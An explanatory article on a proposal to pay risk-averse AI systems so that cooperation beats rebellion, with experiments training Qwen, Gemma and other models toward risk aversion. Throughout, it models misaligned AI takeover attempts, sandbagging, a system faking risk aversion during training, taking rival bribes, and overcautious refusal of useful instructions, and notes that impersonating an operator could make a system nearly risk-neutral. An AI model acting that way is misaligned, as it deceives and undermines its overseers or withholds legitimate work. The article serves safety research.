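This means that exp(−0.01x) must be less than 1/51, so x must be more than 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough. In general, if the agent gives payment a probability q and successful rebellion a probability p, the offer must exceed

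(1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)).

An offer can work only if q, the probability the agent assigns to being paid if it cooperates, is greater than p, the probability it assigns to succeeding if it rebels. The required payment is modest even when q is only slightly larger. For example, it is $852 when q is 50.01% and p is 50%.

The price of cooperation is inversely proportional to α. An agent with α = 0.000001 must be paid about $3.94 million, although it seems almost risk-neutral in small choices. For example, it is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for sure and a 50% chance of $2,001.

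The table shows the offers that different agents need to give up a 50% chance of taking everything.

| Agent | If payment is certain | If payment is 51% likely |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 50% of everything | 98% of everything |
| k = 1/2 | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
| k = 0.1 | 0.1% of everything | 82% of everything |
| CARA, α = 0.000001 | $693,000 | $3.94 million |
| CARA, α = 0.01 | $69 | $394 |

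Ordinary risk aversion is therefore not enough when the agent doubts it will be paid. Even with k = 0.1, the agent values getting everything so much more than getting a small share that only an enormous offer can make up for a 49% chance of getting nothing. The CARA agents accept small offers because, past a certain point, they hardly care about having more.

The $394 is the present value of all the agent's future wages, or about 10 cents a day if the agent discounts the future at 10% a year. Forethought calculates that, for a system producing 100 tokens of text per second, that wage is about 0.1% of what leading AI companies charge for their best models. The agent that needs $3.94 million would cost about $1,000 a day, which might still be much less than its work is worth. Developers would have to pay every running copy, since one copy might not care what the others received.

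Developers could also make an agent too cautious. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates if its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07.

### Why constant absolute risk aversion

The upper bound on utility is one reason Forethought recommends CARA. Another is that a CARA agent's savings don't affect its choices, so the agent won't become more willing to rebel as its wages accumulate. This also makes the agent easier to train, because a trainer can check its choices without knowing what it owns or expects to earn.

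CARA preferences also stay the same when a gamble is repeated. A square-root agent with no money prefers $40 to one coin flip for $100 or nothing, but it values three flips at $126, more than the $120 it could have for certain. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 values three flips at only $114, and it prefers the sure money for any number of flips. Thousands of copies of an AI system might each face the same choice. Copies with square-root utility could all do better by their own preferences if they agreed to take more risks, while CARA copies would have no reason to.

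An intelligent agent might still conclude that it shouldn't prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought concedes that the preference seems unwise, but can't see why an agent would abandon it, since it involves no inconsistency. This suggests that argument alone won't change the agent's preferences, though later training or a change in its goals might.

### Waiting for better odds

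An AI system that is almost certain to win a rebellion will rebel however much it is offered, unless it is even more certain to be paid. Forethought accepts this and intends the proposal for earlier, weaker systems, which would have to consider that an apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test or that other systems might be watching. These weaker systems could help to align their more powerful successors.

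Risk aversion may also deprive people of a warning. A misaligned system that is risk-neutral might rebel with only a 5% chance of success, and its failure would alert its developers. A risk-averse one would keep working for pay until its odds were better, so the first visible rebellion might be one that succeeds.

The proposal is for developers to pay AI systems to reveal that they are misaligned, instead of waiting for a failed attack to warn them. Suppose a system expects a 60% chance of surviving undetected until it can take over, and is 90% confident that its developers will pay it for confessing. If it would otherwise get nothing, $110 is enough to make it confess. Developers could then study the system and test their safety methods on it.

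A well-paid system may be harder to persuade to confess. If it is nearly certain to receive generous wages as long as it keeps quiet, its utility is already close to the maximum, so it would refuse any fee for confessing if it thought that confessing added even a 1% risk of losing its wages. Developers would therefore have to guarantee the wages of systems that confess, and the systems would have to believe the guarantee.

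### Rival bidders and threats

If a few dollars can keep an AI system loyal, a rival such as a criminal, a foreign government or another AI system might be able to bribe it. If the agent is risk-neutral, the rival can make up for the agent's lack of trust by offering more. An offer that the agent thinks is 1% likely to be honoured only has to be a hundred times larger to match one it is sure of.

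Outbidding the developers doesn't work on the CARA agent. If the agent is 51% confident that its developers will pay it $394, it will turn down an offer of the whole universe from a rival it trusts no more than 50%. Forethought thinks the agent would usually trust its developers more, because they would have a record of paying and an outside offer might be a trap.

However, the developers' own offer has to be large enough. If the agent is 90% confident of receiving $394, a rival's offer must be more than 88% credible to win. If the agent's wages are worth only $10, a large offer that is 9% credible will win. The agent might also work for both sides. If it has a 90% chance of $394 from its developers and an independent 50% chance of a fortune from a rival, it will secretly take the rival's job as well, unless it thinks this creates more than about a 13% chance of losing the first job.

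Threats are more worrying than bribes, because a CARA agent is very sensitive to large losses. Suppose someone threatens to destroy all its savings, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that they will. An agent with α = 0.01 and $394 in savings will give up $41 to remove this risk, compared with $4 for a risk-neutral agent. If it has $39,400, it will give up about $38,900, compared with $394 for a risk-neutral agent.

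This is a drawback of paying more than necessary, although Forethought recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum. One reason is that developers might overestimate how risk-averse the agent is. An agent with α = 0.000001 that was guaranteed $394 would still rebel if its chance of success were one in 2,500, and even a thousand times as much money would deter it only up to a chance of about one in three. Another reason is that AI systems may have moral standing, in which case they could be owed decent pay.

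An extortionist's advantage shrinks if giving in is also risky for the agent. If the agent would lose all its savings when its developers caught it helping the extortionist, it would refuse whenever it thought getting caught was more likely than the extortionist carrying out the threat.

The same sensitivity could make the agent disobey its developers. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI system likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. If such an agent cared about human welfare instead of paperclips, it might refuse useful instructions that slightly increased the risk of a disaster, or even try to make humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

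Payment helps if the agent can use the money to make a disaster slightly less bad. An agent that is 90% sure it would still have its pay in a disaster will follow instructions that make disaster up to about ten times as likely. It would need to be 99.9% sure to accept a thousandfold increase. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefers AI systems that aim to follow instructions within fixed rules.

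### Promises to AI systems

Developers control almost everything an AI system sees, so they could easily fake evidence that they keep their promises. Researchers and users also make AI systems offers they don't intend to honour. A system promised payment in ten years may also doubt that the people who made the promise will still be in charge.

A promise of 10 cents a day is easier to believe than a promise of half the universe because breaking it would save so little. Small payments also let developers build a record of thousands of payments made. Forethought recommends that developers pay what they promise, during training and afterwards, and let the systems spend the money. Developers could also reserve a channel for genuine offers and publish their commitments in records that are hard to forge. A charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AI systems' reasonable requests would make the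 promises more credible still, as would laws that let AI systems own property and enforce contracts.

These arrangements would strengthen a promise, but they wouldn't bind everyone. For example, a trust can't pay an AI system if a government seizes the trust's funds. But a CARA agent only needs to think that the promise is more likely to be kept than its own rebellion is to succeed.

### Work that is hard to judge

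A misaligned system could also take the money and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, when good work would make rebellion harder. Suppose that doing a task well would lower the system's chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, and that its developers can check the work. A risk-neutral system would require almost 2% of the universe to do the task well, while the CARA agent with α = 0.01 would require about $2.

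Research on aligning AI systems is harder to check, because a plan may look sound and still leave the AI a way to take over. Suppose good work has a 90% chance of earning the payment. Bad work gives the system a 50% chance of taking over and, if that fails, a 40% chance that its developers pay it anyway. The CARA agent will do good work for about $125. But if the developers miss so many faults that the 40% chance rises to 80%, no payment is large enough to make the agent do good work.

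Developers can lower that chance by auditing parts of the work in depth or having another AI system criticise it. They can also delay payment until they know more. If the agent is 51% confident of payment and good work would remove its 50% chance of taking over, a payment due in five years has to be $633 instead of $394. The delay costs little extra, but it gives the agent more time to doubt the promise.

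### Training with real gambles

The obvious way to train an AI system to be risk-averse is to offer it gambles and reward the choices that a CARA agent would make. Forethought suggests using real money or computing power, because a system that is cautious only with worthless points might still gamble with resources that serve its goals. Even then, the system might learn to be cautious when it is told the odds but not when it has to estimate its chances of rebelling successfully.

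A second method, payment-augmented reinforcement learning, builds the risk attitude into ordinary training. Developers pay the system according to how well it does on each task, and the pay rises faster than the score. For a system that starts with nothing, one version of the rule for α = 0.01 is

payment = −100 × ln(1 − 0.9 × score),

where the score runs from 0 to 1. Half marks earn $60 and full marks earn $230. The expected utility of the pay to a CARA agent is then always 0.9 times the average score, so training for the highest average score also trains the system to choose as a CARA agent would with the money.

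For example, a sure score of 0.55 earns $68, while an even chance of full marks or nothing earns $115 on average. A risk-neutral system that wanted money would gamble, but training would favour the sure score. If a task has only two possible scores, there is no such trade-off, and every agent should try to succeed. In that case, developers could let the system bet on its own success.

### From $100 prizes to the universe

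Developers can't safely train an AI system by giving it real opportunities to take over, so they have to hope that caution about small sums will carry over to enormous ones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does in the language model Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on hypothetical gambles with prizes of at most $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each test question included a "cooperate" option with a better chance of a modest prize and a "rebel" option with a worse chance of a huge one.

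Before training, the model cooperated about 2% of the time at the largest stakes. The researchers compared four methods:

| Method | What the model learned from | Rate of cooperation at the largest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples of risk-averse choices | about 70% |
| Tie training | The same, with some questions in which the best options were tied | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of risk-averse and risk-neutral answers | 52% |
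| Activation steering | No new training, but a change to its internal signals as it answers | 39% |

The results were similar for other sizes of Qwen3 and for models from the Gemma and Llama families. In the abstract on the conference website, Zhang and colleagues report slightly lower rates for the first three methods and add that activation steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. Training didn't significantly reduce the model's score on a general knowledge test.

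Training on such small sums produced a large change, but a model that rebels 30% of the time is not safe. If its choices were independent, it would have less than a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. The researchers agree that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe. The results may also differ for leading models. Mikaelson and colleagues found that those models become more cautious as stakes rise even without this training, whereas Qwen3-8B does not.

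### Training a cautious character

A model trained on worked gambles may learn to answer that kind of question without becoming cautious in general. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (September 2026) tried describing a character instead. They wrote twelve versions of a constitution, a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". Each version also gave the CARA formula with α = 0.01.

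The training used two copies of the same model, a teacher with the constitution in its instructions and a student without it. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one, and then learned to answer more as the teacher would have. None of these questions offered a choice among gambles with stated odds, which is the format of the test that Zhang and colleagues had designed.

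The table shows how often four models cooperated, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The baselines are fine-tuning, tie training and preference optimisation, which all used the same format as the test.

| Model | Untrained | Best baseline | Best character-trained student | Its teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 69% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 43% | 39% | 86% |
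| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 66% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 89% | 91% | 88% |

All four models could play the character when the constitution was in their prompt, but only the Gemma models learned it well from training. The table also overstates how well character training works, because the researchers used these same scores to pick the best of the twelve constitutions. On Gemma-4-31B, the twelve students scored from 45% to 91%. Constitutions worked better when they described the kind of agent the model was than when they gave it procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. The Gemma models barely changed over the first few million tokens of training, then improved sharply.

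The ranking reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the question. They embedded the decision in a larger task, had the model act through a software tool, replaced numerical odds with words, or asked it to divide a budget freely. The Qwen students made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the baselines on those models. On the Gemma models, the best baseline beat the student. How risk-averse a model appears therefore depends heavily on how the question is asked, so these results are a poor basis for predicting what it would do with a real chance to take over.

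Some of the apparent success was excessive caution. When dividing a budget between a safe option and a gamble, the best Gemma-4-31B student put nothing into the gamble on all 64 questions, although a CARA agent would have put in between 8% and 69%. It also refused each of 64 gambles that were only slightly better than the safe option. An agent like this might well decline to rebel, but it might also prefer a small, safe theft to a larger, less certain wage.

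As a side effect, the training also made all four models more short-sighted on a set of questions about whether to take a smaller reward sooner or a larger one later. For comparison, the researchers trained each model on an unrelated character who looks after a small-town mineral museum.

| Model | Short-sighted answers before training | After risk-averse training (average) | After training on the museum character |
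|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

On the Qwen models, at least half of the increase also appeared with the museum character, so that part may have come from the training method. On the Gemma models, most of the increase seems to come from the risk-averse character. A short-sighted system would be less interested in a takeover that required years of preparation, but it would also care less about wages that its developers held back until they could judge its work. If it discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%, the $633 payment due in five years would have to be about $3,000 to be worth the same to the system.

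The constitutions could also create a new weakness, because they instructed the model to adopt whatever value of α its developers or operator specified. This lets a business choose how cautious its AI system should be, but someone impersonating the operator might set α close to zero and make the system nearly risk-neutral.

### Could a model fake risk aversion?

An AI system that already had ambitious goals and understood that it was in training could choose the $40 every time and rebel later. Its answers would match a CARA agent's, so no amount of training on small gambles would correct it. Forethought calls this a serious danger but thinks it is less likely with this training target than with others, because a system could learn risk aversion before it was capable of such deception. In support, it cites a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues used only 32 training examples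 to make GPT-4o choose cautiously.

It also argues that risk aversion is a broad target for training because it is compatible with many different goals. A system trained to follow instructions may learn any of countless wrong goals instead. A risk-averse system could also want the wrong things, such as paperclips or staples, but this wouldn't matter as long as it preferred a likely wage to a small chance of gaining the universe. This argument is reasonable about goals, but it doesn't show how the system will treat stakes far larger than any in its training. Developers can train on prizes below $1,000 and test on prizes up to $100,000, but even the largest of these is tiny compared with what a system might gain by not cooperating.

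### Agents that remain convex

If training fails and the agent is still risk-seeking, wages won't buy its cooperation. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of taking over and is certain that its developers will pay. To cooperate, it needs a millionth of all resources if its utility is the square root of its share, and a thousandth if it is risk-neutral. A risk-seeking agent needs 3% if its utility is the square of its share (k = 2), and half if its utility is the tenth power of its share (k = 10). If the two risk-seeking agents are only 51% confident of payment, they need 4% and 54%.

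Paying such an agent a small wage could make things worse, because it would value the money mainly as a stake in a larger gamble and might spend it on improving its chances of taking over. Developers would do better to keep those chances close to zero or not deploy the agent at all.

They might not know that they had to. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 − exp(−0.01w) + 1,000r², where w is its wealth in dollars and r is its share of all resources. When it chooses between $40 for sure and a coin flip for $100,000 or nothing, r is so small that the last term makes no difference, and the agent chooses exactly as the CARA agent would. But controlling all resources would give it a utility of 1,001, while no affordable wage is worth more than about 1. It would therefore rebel if its chance of taking everything were better than about one in 1,000.
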